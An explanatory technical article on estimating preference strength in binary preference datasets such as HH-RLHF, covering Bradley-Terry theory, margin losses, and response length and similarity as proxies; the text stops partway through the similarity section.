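# Proxy measures of preference strength in datasets without scores

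## What is preference strength, and what is lost when a dataset records only the winner?

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses, then picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair. Preference strength is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. It is large in a strong pair and close to zero in a weak pair, where the annotator's choice is almost arbitrary. Many datasets record which response was chosen but not the preference strength.

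Developers use the pairs to train a language model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that learns from the pairs to give any response a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against a frozen reference model (usually the same model before this stage of training).

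However the labels were produced, some are mistakes, and researchers who want to know how much mistakes matter often add some on purpose. A flip swaps the chosen and rejected labels of a pair. A noise condition is a version of a dataset in which a stated rule decides which labels to flip, and the flip rate is the share of all pairs with flipped labels. Flipping a tenth of the pairs is fairly mild if they are all near-ties, but not if one answer in each pair is right and the other is dangerous. To build either condition, researchers have to know which pairs are of which kind.

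### From strength to a label

The standard account of how strength turns into a label goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Their model gives every item a hidden score and treats each comparison as a chance event, tilted towards the item with the higher score. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for language models, the scores are rewards and the tilt is a logistic function:

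P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Here r is the reward of a response, and Δ, the difference between the two rewards, is the preference strength. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change them. A trained reward model provides an estimate of Δ, called the reward gap.

For a pair with a gap of 0.2, the probability that an annotator picks the response the dataset lists as chosen is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%. That means about 55 out of a hundred annotators would pick it. For a pair with a gap of 2.94, the same formula gives about 95%. The first pair is nearly a tie and the second is close to settled, but the dataset records both the same way, with one response marked chosen and the other marked rejected.

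Developers usually fit a reward model by minimizing −log σ(Δ), averaged over all pairs, and this loss doesn't depend on how strongly the annotator felt either.

### Why one label cannot fix the strength of its own pair

If n annotators judge the same pair and k of them pick the listed winner, the gap that best fits their votes is log(k / (n − k)). That gap is 0.2 for 55 votes out of 100 and 2.94 for 95 out of 100, so enough votes recover the strength of the preference. With only one annotator, the winner has one vote and the loser has none, so the best-fitting gap is infinite for every pair.

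The likelihood of a single label is σ(Δ), which keeps increasing as Δ grows. A gap of 3 fits the label better than a gap of 2, and a gap of 30 fits better still, whether the two options were nearly tied or one was clearly preferred.

This problem is well known in statistics. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* shows that some patterns of results produce estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes the same problem in sports, where a player who has won at least once and never lost gets an infinite rating. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite estimate, once a constraint fixes the arbitrary constant. If an arrow runs from each item to every item it has beaten, there must be a path along the arrows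 from every item to every other item. A single preference pair has only one arrow, so it doesn't meet this condition.

And a preference dataset is mostly a heap of lone pairs. Nobody compares an answer about tax law with a poem about herons, so the prompts form thousands of islands with no arrows between them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, makes identifiability depend on a connected graph of comparisons or, in models that also use measured features of the items, on the graph and the features together. The reward model's way out is roughly the feature-based one. It computes every score from the text with a single shared set of weights, so whatever it learns from one pair carries over to pairs that read similarly. (The review's result covers a particular statistical model and not neural networks, but the idea is the same.)

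So any estimate of a single pair's preference strength has to use information beyond the recorded winner. That information can come from other pairs, through a reward model, or from another source, such as a second opinion or a measurable property of the text. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the unrecorded strength.

Under Bradley–Terry, binary labels carry information about preference strength only because annotators are inconsistent. If everybody always picked the better response, weak and strong pairs would both come out at 100 to 0, and no number of binary labels would separate them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that, in this noiseless case, no algorithm given only the winning responses can always select the language model its developer would like best. Their proof needs just two prompts. Model A does better on a medical question,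 say, and model B does better on a request for a limerick. Two developers, Ann and Bob, agree about both winners, but Ann cares far more about the medical question and Bob cares far more about the limerick. They have identical datasets, so any algorithm must select the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

A reward model can pool evidence across different pairs. If thousands of pairs contain a factual error on one side, the model can learn how often such errors lose without seeing any pair twice, and Bradley–Terry will convert that frequency into a gap between scores. Pooling partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that real datasets typically hold only one comparison per pair. Their other objection, that even a perfectly known frequency may be the wrong quantity, is harder to answer.

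### Four things that go by the name of strength

In the literature, "strength" refers to at least four quantities: a gap in utility, a probability of choice, the degree of preference an annotator states, and agreement among annotators. These quantities are often correlated, but they need not be.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines preference strength as the utility gap, meaning how much better one item is than the other for the person judging. This gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. In the paper's example, an AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Ranking the three outcomes doesn't settle the choice, because it also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

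Bradley–Terry assumes that a fixed curve relates the utility gap to the choice probability, but real preferences may not follow it. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so the model assigns about equal gaps, although one improvement matters far more. The curve also flattens as the gap grows, which makes large gaps hard to distinguish. A gap of 4.6 gives a choice probability of 99% and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%, and telling them apart would take hundreds of judgements of the same pair.

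Researchers can also ask labelers directly how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state how much they would hypothetically pay to move from one response to the other, on more than 25,000 pairs drawn from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models. The values in two of their examples are roughly what a measure of strength should give. A high-value example, at 6.34, pairs a normal answer about data structures with a response consisting only of "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. A low-value example, at 0.13, pairs two accurate explanations of the nuclear family, and the winner is a bit more formal and informative.

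Whitfill and Slocum also use these amounts as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but this evidence is less convincing than the spelling-error argument. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on winners alone. However, its training minimizes squared error against those amounts, so the comparison favors that model. They also point out that the amounts, pooled over all pairs, don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise within a single comparison and makes no assumption about how gaps are spread across different pairs.

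Stated degrees on a rating scale are cheaper to collect than willingness to pay, but coarser. A 5 isn't meaningfully five times a 1, and people can prefer one of two items they rate equally. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated each response separately on a five-point scale and then compared the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Conversely, in 7.4% of samples, the scores differed by a point or more but the overall preference was zero.

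Those zeros came from disagreement. The annotators could not call a tie, so a zero could arise only from averaging, as when two people lean slightly one way and a third leans slightly the other. A split vote sometimes means a weak preference, but it can also mean that half the annotators strongly want brevity and the other half strongly want detail. Wang and colleagues dropped a tenth of their tasks because even the three closest judgements on each lay more than two points apart.

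Small panels also add sampling error. If three annotators vote independently with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, all three agree on about 86% of pairs with a gap of 2.94, but also on about 26% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. A unanimous panel of three is therefore decent evidence of a strong preference, but far from proof. Kaufmann and colleagues treat both agreement and response time as noisy, confounded signals. Quick answers often go with strong preferences, for example, but some annotators are simply quick. Their method for training reward models therefore compares such signals only within similar groups, such as the judgements of one annotator.

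Still, the four quantities are related, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, provides decent evidence of this. Annotators picked a winner and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). On Meta's helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model picked the same winner as the annotators in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of the rest. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were more distinct. So stated degree, agreement and predictability increase together, at least on average over a large dataset.

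### Which datasets record strength

| Dataset | Who judged | What it records about strength |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's annotations for Llama 2 | People | One of four degrees for each choice |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People, usually three to five per pair | A signed degree from −3 to 3 with no zero, alongside separate five-point ratings |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | A score from 1 to 10 for each response |
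| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | Nothing beyond chosen and rejected |

The MultiPref dataset also records a degree of preference. UltraFeedback differs from the other datasets in the table because a language model assigns its scores, and the strength of a preference is the difference between two of them. Those scores may reflect what people would say, but they are already a kind of proxy.

The missing information matters most in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Llama 2* reports about 166,000 comparisons in it, all binary, which Meta mixed into the training data for its own reward models. Many of the labels appear unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing gets 50%. The same kind of model scored above 80% after training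 on HelpSteer2. Label noise is one explanation, but the dataset records an honest vote on a near-tie the same way as a mistake on a pair with a clear winner, so the labels alone can't show which is more common in HH-RLHF.

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, put the share of weak pairs in UltraFeedback, those that GPT-4 rates as equal, at about 17%. They give no derivation, so it's hard to know how sensitive the figure is to the version of the dataset or to what counts as equal. Tied scores also don't necessarily mean that there is no real preference, since the human raters of HelpSteer2 often preferred one of two responses that they had scored the same. Wang and colleagues report a similar share of zero-preference samples, 22%, but their figure measures split votes among people. Neither figure is an estimate of how many weak pairs are in HH-RLHF.

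### What researchers do with strength when they have it

The most direct use is a margin in the training loss. Meta turned the four degrees of the Llama 2 annotations into a number m, larger for more distinct pairs, and placed it inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With m = 1, a pair whose scores differ by 1 gets the same loss that a tied pair would get without the margin, so training pushes the two scores apart for longer. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with clearly separable responses. Meta removed the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished after the data had grown, but it still filtered out pairs with similar responses. Lambert writes that people have used the magnitude of preferences to improve training, but that the common practice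 is to reduce everything to chosen and rejected.

Where the number goes in the formula seems to matter. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with the ordinary loss, with the margin loss, and with a version that multiplies the loss by the stated degree:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The weighted loss works like showing the model a strong pair two or three times. On the RewardBench test, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5, and the weighted loss reached 92.7. When the models started from a network already trained to predict helpfulness, the ordinary, margin and weighted losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. These gains are small, and the margin added little or nothing. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that the way strength is used also mattered for DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. Margins taken from the ground-truth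 scores raised test accuracy from 61.5% with a fixed margin to 64.0% when they were rescaled, but made no difference otherwise.

Accuracy may not show the benefit of recording preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO and another with a variant that fits the stated payments. On held-out pairs, both produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.1% for DPO and 51.6% for the variant. When each pair was weighted by what the labelers would pay, the figures were 52.8% for DPO and 56.7% for the variant. On style, the variant did worse than DPO, 55.6% against 66.7%. The strength information changed which pairs the model got right but barely changed how many. That fits their theorem rather well, since a winner-only dataset provides no way to trade one prompt off against another.

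Preference strength can also be used to filter data, though the evidence for doing so is mixed. Wang and colleagues excluded their zero-preference samples because such labels might add noise. When Nath and colleagues dropped equally rated pairs, win rate fell by about 2 percentage points for one version of their method and about 4 for the other. Their training objective has separate terms for learning from good responses and unlearning bad ones, so it can learn from ties in a way that plain DPO might not. Filtering also depends on how strength is measured. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) finds that a reward model's gap and the gap implied by the language model's own probabilities often lead to opposite decisions about the same pair.

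Designing label noise depends on preference strength more than any of these. Under Bradley–Terry, a label with a reward gap of Δ is e^Δ times as likely as its flip. Flipping the near-tie from earlier replaces a label that had a 55% chance with one that had a 45% chance, which a different annotator could easily have produced, whereas flipping the strong pair replaces a 95% outcome with a 5% one. Each flip lowers the log-likelihood of the data under the true rewards by exactly Δ. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with a 10% flip rate, the thousand flips therefore lower the log-likelihood by 200 if they fall on pairs with a gap of 0.2, and by 2,940 if they fall on pairs with a gap of 2.94. The second drop is nearly fifteen times as large at the same flip rate, but a researcher with only HH-RLHF's labels could not tell which of the two conditions she had created.

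## Does a length difference show how strong a preference is?

HH-RLHF doesn't record preference strength, but it contains the text of both responses, and length is the easiest property of a text to measure. The length difference is the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. Computing it for a whole dataset takes seconds and requires no model or annotators. Anyone who uses it as a proxy has to assume that it is large when the preference is strong and close to zero when the preference is weak.

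### Several measurements under one name

The chosen response's length minus the rejected one's is positive when the longer response won and negative when the shorter one won. The absolute difference and the ratio of the longer length to the shorter both ignore which response won. The logarithm of the chosen length divided by the rejected length keeps that information, because it is negative when the shorter response won.

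| Pair | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Signed difference | Absolute difference | Longer ÷ shorter | Log of chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | +30 | 30 | 4.00 | +1.39 |
| B | 430 | 380 | +50 | 50 | 1.13 | +0.12 |
| C | 60 | 180 | −120 | 120 | 3.00 | −1.10 |

The four formulas rank the same three pairs in four different orders. From strongest to weakest, the absolute difference gives C, B, A and the signed difference gives B, A, C. The plain ratio gives A, C, B and the log ratio gives A, B, C.

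Using the absolute difference assumes that responses that differ in length also differ in quality, whichever one won. Using the signed difference assumes that longer responses are better and that every extra word adds the same amount of quality. Under that assumption, pair C is probably mislabelled rather than just weak. Subtraction also gives 30 extra words the same weight whether they are added to a 10-word answer or a 400-word one, whereas a ratio gives every doubling the same weight.

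The signed and absolute length differences match whenever the longer response won. When the shorter one won, as often happens, they rank those pairs in opposite orders. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions, picking the longer answer matches the label only 55.7% of the time, so the two versions conflict on roughly four pairs in ten.

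The length difference also depends on whether length is counted in characters, words or tokens, which are the chunks of characters that language models process. A short common word is usually one token and a rare word is several. "Acetylsalicylic acid" is eight characters longer than "It is a pill" but two words shorter, so even the sign of the difference can depend on the unit.

The ratio of two lengths also depends on where the counting starts. HH-RLHF stores each response at the end of a whole dialogue, and the two dialogues in a pair normally share everything before the final reply. Including the shared text doesn't change the difference in length, but it moves the ratio closer to 1. If replies of 80 and 40 words follow a shared conversation of 400 words, the difference is 40 words either way, but counting the conversation lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.09.

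### How length passes for strength

Length confounding is the error of mistaking an effect of length for an effect of preference strength when length affects both the proxy and the label. An annotator may prefer a longer response because it contains more, such as a step or warning that the other response lacks. The annotator may also mistake length for care and choose the longer response even though the extra words don't improve it.

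The prompt can also determine how long the responses are. Two stories about a lighthouse will both be long, and their lengths may differ by a hundred words through chance alone. If the prompt is "Is 91 prime?", both responses will be very short, though one of them may be wrong. The difference in word count doesn't show what caused it.

Suppose a researcher sorts a dataset by signed length difference, keeps the top tenth as her strong pairs, and trains a model on them. The model beats one trained on a random tenth. This doesn't show that strong pairs are better training data, because the longer response won in every pair she kept, so the model also learned to write longer answers. If the judge in her evaluation favors long answers, the model would have won even if the pairs were no stronger than average. Length could also explain the result if she flipped the labels of those pairs instead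 of keeping them.

A pair can have a large length difference even when the preference is weak. In an invented example, a user asks how to hard-boil an egg. The rejected response is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", which is 11 words. The chosen response gives the same two instructions in 70 words, adding a greeting, a restatement of the question and good wishes for breakfast. The preference is weak, and another annotator might well choose the shorter response. But the difference is +59 words and the ratio is above 6, so the preference looks strong under all the formulas.

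Two responses about roasting a chicken can differ in only one word. The chosen response advises the user to cook it until the center is above 74 °C, and the rejected one has "below" instead. Both words have five letters, so the responses are the same length in words and characters. The pair is therefore a tie by any of the formulas, even though following the rejected answer could make people ill.

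In the last pair, a user asks how to track an ex-partner through her phone. The chosen response is a nine-word refusal, and the rejected one is 300 words of working instructions. The preference is strong, but the signed length difference is −291, which would look like a serious labelling error if longer responses were assumed to be better. The absolute difference, 291, correctly ranks the preference as strong, though it would be the same if the annotator had chosen the harmful instructions.

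Suppose the user in the egg pair had mentioned an egg allergy, and the 59 extra words warned them not to eat the egg. The preference for the longer response would then be strong, but every length measurement would stay the same.

### How much length predicts

Longer responses tend to win, but the advantage is modest. Besides the 55.7% on WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues report that the longer response wins in 59.6% of pairs for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes supplied the labels. The figure is 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a language model was asked to write good and bad responses. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 59.8% for its evaluation set, held out from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people ranked.

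The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages to the scale of preference strength. A 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, which is hardly more than the near-tie of 0.2 from the previous section. A researcher who knows only which WebGPT answer is longer can therefore infer very little about which answer won, and even less about by how much.

The length difference is even smaller in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen responses are on average only 16 characters, or 2.87 words, longer than rejected ones. Most of the differences are close to zero, with a few large ones in long tails. Their average lengths, 956 characters for chosen and 940 for rejected, probably cover whole dialogues and not just the final replies. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality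 in Direct Preference Optimization*, found means of 79.6 and 75.7 tokens for the answers alone, which is only a little over 300 characters at about four characters per token.

The two sets of figures show about the same difference in length, since 3.9 tokens is about 16 characters, as expected if the shared conversation cancels out. But the ratios differ, with the chosen text 1.7% longer by one count and 5% longer by the other.

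A difference of 100 characters is small relative to a 950-character dialogue, but it is about a third of a typical final reply, so it may not count as "close to zero". Still, if most pairs are in the middle of the distribution, sorting HH-RLHF by length difference ranks most of the dataset on a handful of words. Only pairs in the tails differ clearly in length, and they probably include an unusually large share of prompts that invite long answers.

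Length is still somewhat useful in this dataset. Adding response length as an input to Oprea and Bâra's reward model raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%, which makes sense because the dataset is partly about harmlessness.

### What happened when length was the reward

The best-known experiment on length is now mostly history, since it used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Singhal and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on length and nothing else:

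reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when a response has exactly the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. OpenAI models compared the trained model's answers to 500 held-out prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward won 56% of the comparisons, and a model trained with an ordinary learned reward won 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on the Stack Exchange questions, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

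A preference for long answers can't fully explain the judges' choices. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each WebGPT prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained model, yet they won only 48% of the time.

So training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the cause was the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty discourages easy ways of getting longer, such as repetition, and may have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Without it, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53%. If this explanation is right, some of the length in this experiment came from added content.

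None of this tests length as a measure of strength within a pair, but another of their analyses comes closer. For each training pair, they averaged the reward gap over several passes through the data, then grouped the pairs by that average. The higher the average, the more often the longer response was chosen. In most pairs with strongly negative averages, where the reward model was confident and wrong, the shorter response was chosen.

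This is weak evidence that length tracks preference strength, because it is close to circular. The reward model learned from labels that favored longer responses, so its confidence partly reflects length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt averaged 0.72.

Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained reward models on OpenAssistant and tested them with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt". Accuracy barely changed, falling from 63.0% to 62.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and rising for some others. The models picked the same response as they had with the real prompts in at least 88% of pairs, and their scores rose roughly in line with response length. Because the scores depended so little on the prompt, they can hardly show whether a short answer was the right one.

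### Longer winners in a clinical study

Experts seem to favor longer answers too. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models. The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In 46% of the roughly 5,200 comparisons with full scores, the clinician rated the chosen answer no safer than the rejected one.

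The title overstates this a little. If the chosen answer was no safer in 46% of votes, it was safer in the other 54%, and it was less safe in only 4%. Preference and safety are clearly correlated to some extent. But the chosen answer was often no safer, so a longer chosen answer can't be assumed to be a safer one.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to length. Elhassan and colleagues predicted the votes from length together with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. These features fitted the votes slightly better than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551 (zero would mean that the features don't help). But clarity and completeness are real merits, and this result doesn't separate their effect from that of length. All the features together reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two figures, so the two groups share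 much of their information.

Long answers also failed on harmlessness more often than short ones, in 49.7% of ratings against 22.6%. The prompts could explain some of this difference, because long case descriptions also had a higher failure rate than short ones (36.9% against 22.0%), and complicated cases plausibly draw longer answers. These rates are also puzzlingly high, since the highest failure rate in the study's breakdown by model is 18%, so the direction of the effect is probably more trustworthy than its size.

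None of these studies correlates the length difference with the preference strength that annotators stated, which would be the most direct comparison. A researcher could easily do this with the degrees of preference in HelpSteer2-Preference. Without that correlation, the case for the proxy rests on length predicting the winner. But if annotators leaned slightly towards longer answers in every pair, close or not, length would predict winners without separating weak preferences from strong ones.

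### Separating length from content

A simple remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer and shorter responses win equally often. When Singhal and colleagues did this with WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, though training on fewer pairs may explain part of the drop. On the Stack Exchange data, the reward model trained on balanced pairs was still right 61.9% of the time. The language model trained with it wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257) and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons. So a reward model could learn much more besides length from the Stack Exchange data than from WebGPT.

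Park and colleagues put the signed length difference into the DPO loss instead:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

The implicit reward gap is computed from the language model's probabilities relative to the reference model's, and α sets how much each token of length difference counts. With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the sigmoid's input. At the start of training, this lowers the weight on the pair's gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

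Park and colleagues train hardest on pairs whose chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one, which is the opposite of using signed length difference as a measure of preference strength. They do so because ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, although the chosen answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones. Their correction raised win rates on HH-RLHF by close to 20% among models that wrote answers of similar length, with GPT-4 as the judge.

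Neither remedy shows what would have happened to a particular pair if only the length had been different. That requires counterfactual pairs, which Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. The first kind of pair keeps the meaning the same but changes the length by adding filler, repeating sentences or pruning. The second keeps the length about the same but changes the content, for example by swapping a correct detail for a wrong one. The padded egg answer is a small example of the first kind, and the chicken pair is a small example of the second.

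Kim and colleagues first used the same-meaning rewrites to diagnose length bias. When a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, they shorten A to about B's length, or lengthen B to about A's, and score the pair again. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they count the original preference as length-biased.

Kim and colleagues flagged 47% of 49,861 pairs this way. They deliberately sampled pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general. It also describes the choices of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, not people. Although they filtered their rewrites for meaning, a rewrite may still lose something, so a careful 300-word answer cut to 80 words sometimes should lose the comparison.

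They then retrained the reward model on the rewritten pairs and tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena in which the preferred response was much shorter. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. At least on this test, retraining removed the model's preference for longer responses but did not teach it to recognize a better short answer. Its average on the RewardBench test was also near 50%.

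The results were better when the new reward was used to train a language model. That model won 37.2% of comparisons against a Llama 2 chat model after a correction for length, up from 19.0%, and its answers were little more than half as long. Without the correction the gain was smaller, from 28.5% to 32.6%.

Cai and colleagues keep the response fixed and change the prompt, an approach they call response-conditioned Bradley–Terry modelling. Take the 70-word egg answer. They would pair the original question with a version that adds "in 30 words or fewer". The answer breaks the new instruction, so the reward model should score it higher under the original question:

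P(original prompt beats constrained prompt, given the response) = σ(r(original prompt, response) − r(constrained prompt, response))

For the rejected response, Cai and colleagues do the reverse and add a limit that the response meets, so it should score higher under the constrained prompt. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so a preference for long answers can't produce the right label. The reward model has to learn how the response relates to the instruction. They train it on these comparisons together with the ordinary pairs.

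To test the result, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each evaluation pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meanings similar. Always picking the longer response gets exactly half of these right. An ordinary reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 55.6%, and the response-conditioned one got 72.4%. An earlier method called ODIN, which gives the reward model a separate output to capture the effect of length, got 60.9%.

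Both kinds of comparison were necessary. When Cai and colleagues trained on the chosen responses alone, the reward model gave answers lower scores whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if the answer met it. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and they haven't tried it on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

### When longer really is better

However, length is sometimes part of quality, as Cai and colleagues point out. If a user asks for 500 words, an 80-word answer is worse because it is short, and a method that forces reward and length to be unrelated would score it incorrectly. A longer answer may also tell the user more. For example, a list of drug interactions that leaves out half of them is both shorter and worse. The clinicians' ratings of completeness presumably capture some of this.

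The reply is right, but it supports using length only where extra words reliably add content. A researcher could reasonably use the signed difference for prompts that ask for coverage, such as lists of side effects or steps in a procedure, if the responses come from similar models that pad their responses to a similar degree. She should compare pairs within one type of prompt, since a 50-word difference means much more between two definitions than between two stories. Stated preference strengths for a sample of the pairs would also help her check whether the longer winners won by more.

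The absolute difference is harder to defend because it doesn't show which response is longer. It might pick out pairs whose responses took very different approaches, like the refusal and the tracking instructions, but it can't distinguish those pairs from ones where one response is just padded. Neither version suits factual questions with short answers or requests that a model should refuse. HH-RLHF contains many such requests, which is a good reason to distrust length there even when the difference is large.

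Using length difference is easiest to justify when the study is about length itself. A researcher studying how a bias towards long answers affects training should select or flip pairs by length, report the formula and the unit, and call the result a length condition, not a strength condition.

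## Does similarity between two responses show a weak preference?

The two answers about roasting a chicken were the same length, so comparing their lengths couldn't reveal the one word that made one of them dangerous. Similarity measures instead compare the wording or meaning of two responses. Using similarity as a proxy for preference strength assumes that the more alike two responses are, the weaker the preference between them.

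The assumption is exactly true only when two responses are identical, because neither is better and the preference strength is zero. If they differ only by a comma, an annotator has almost no basis for preferring one, and her choice is close to random. It seems natural to extend this to responses that are very similar. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) does so for simulated control tasks, where labels are more likely to flip when two sequences of movements are similar.

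There is some evidence that similarity between two responses shows a weak preference. Llama 2's annotators agreed with one another more often when the responses were more distinct. A listening test gives a cleaner example from outside language models. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) played 92 people recordings that four programs had cleaned of background noise. In one task, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, they heard it in about 55% of trials.

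In the other task, listeners compared two clips and could answer "no preference", but they named a favorite in 68% of trials. In some of those trials, the listener probably couldn't tell the clips apart, and such labels are nearly pure noise.

People can hear a difference between two clips without agreeing on which is better. Listeners could tell any two of the four programs apart at above-chance rates, but they showed no clear overall preference among three of them.

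### Four ways to measure similarity

Suppose a user asks how often to water a fern. One response is "Water the fern twice a week", and the other is "Water the fern once a week in winter".

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the distance is three word edits: replacing "twice" with "once", adding "in" and adding "winter". Dividing by the length of the longer response, eight words, gives a normalized distance of 0.375, or a similarity of 0.625.

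Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. The fern responses share five of their nine distinct words (water, the, fern, a, week), so their overlap is 0.56. This measure ignores word order. BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, also counts matching sequences of words, so it depends partly on order.

Cosine similarity compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v:

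cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike the first two measures, this one can be high for a paraphrase that shares no words with the original.

The difference in model probability is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to the two responses, given the prompt. Huang and Goyal (2025) point out in *DCRM* that two responses can have very different wording and about the same probability, or similar wording and very different probabilities. A small difference therefore shows only that the model would be about equally likely to write either response, not that the responses resemble each other.

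All four measures compare the responses with each other. The similarity between a response and its prompt is closer to a measure of relevance and can't replace them. If two responses each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the prompt, their similarity with each other could be anything from 0.28 to 1.

### How length affects similarity

An edit distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two lengths or larger than the longer length. The padded egg answer has 70 words and the plain one has 11, so their distance is between 59 and 70 edits whatever the words are. Sorting pairs like this by edit distance therefore mostly sorts them by length difference.

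Raw edit distance also depends on how long both responses are. Two ten-word answers are never more than ten edits apart, while two 300-word stories could easily be 200 apart. Sorting by raw edit distance would make nearly every pair of short answers look like a weak preference, as sorting by length difference would.

Dividing the distance by the longer response's length fixes the second problem but barely reduces the first. The egg pair's normalized distance is still at least 59/70, or 0.84. Word overlap has the same weakness. The plain egg answer has ten distinct words, so if the padded one has fifty, their overlap can't exceed 0.2.

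A researcher could instead divide the number of distinct shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter response. The egg pair would then score 1 if the longer answer contained every word in the plain answer, whether its other words were padding or the allergy warning.

Log-probabilities depend on length too, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and each token normally lowers it. If each token lowers it by 0.5 on average, 100 extra tokens lower it by 50. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect. Cosine similarity has no built-in dependence on length, but added text still changes an embedding. With any of these measures, it helps to compare only pairs whose two responses are about equally long.

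### Small differences that matter and large ones that don't

The first two measures can rank pairs in the wrong order even when the responses are the same length:

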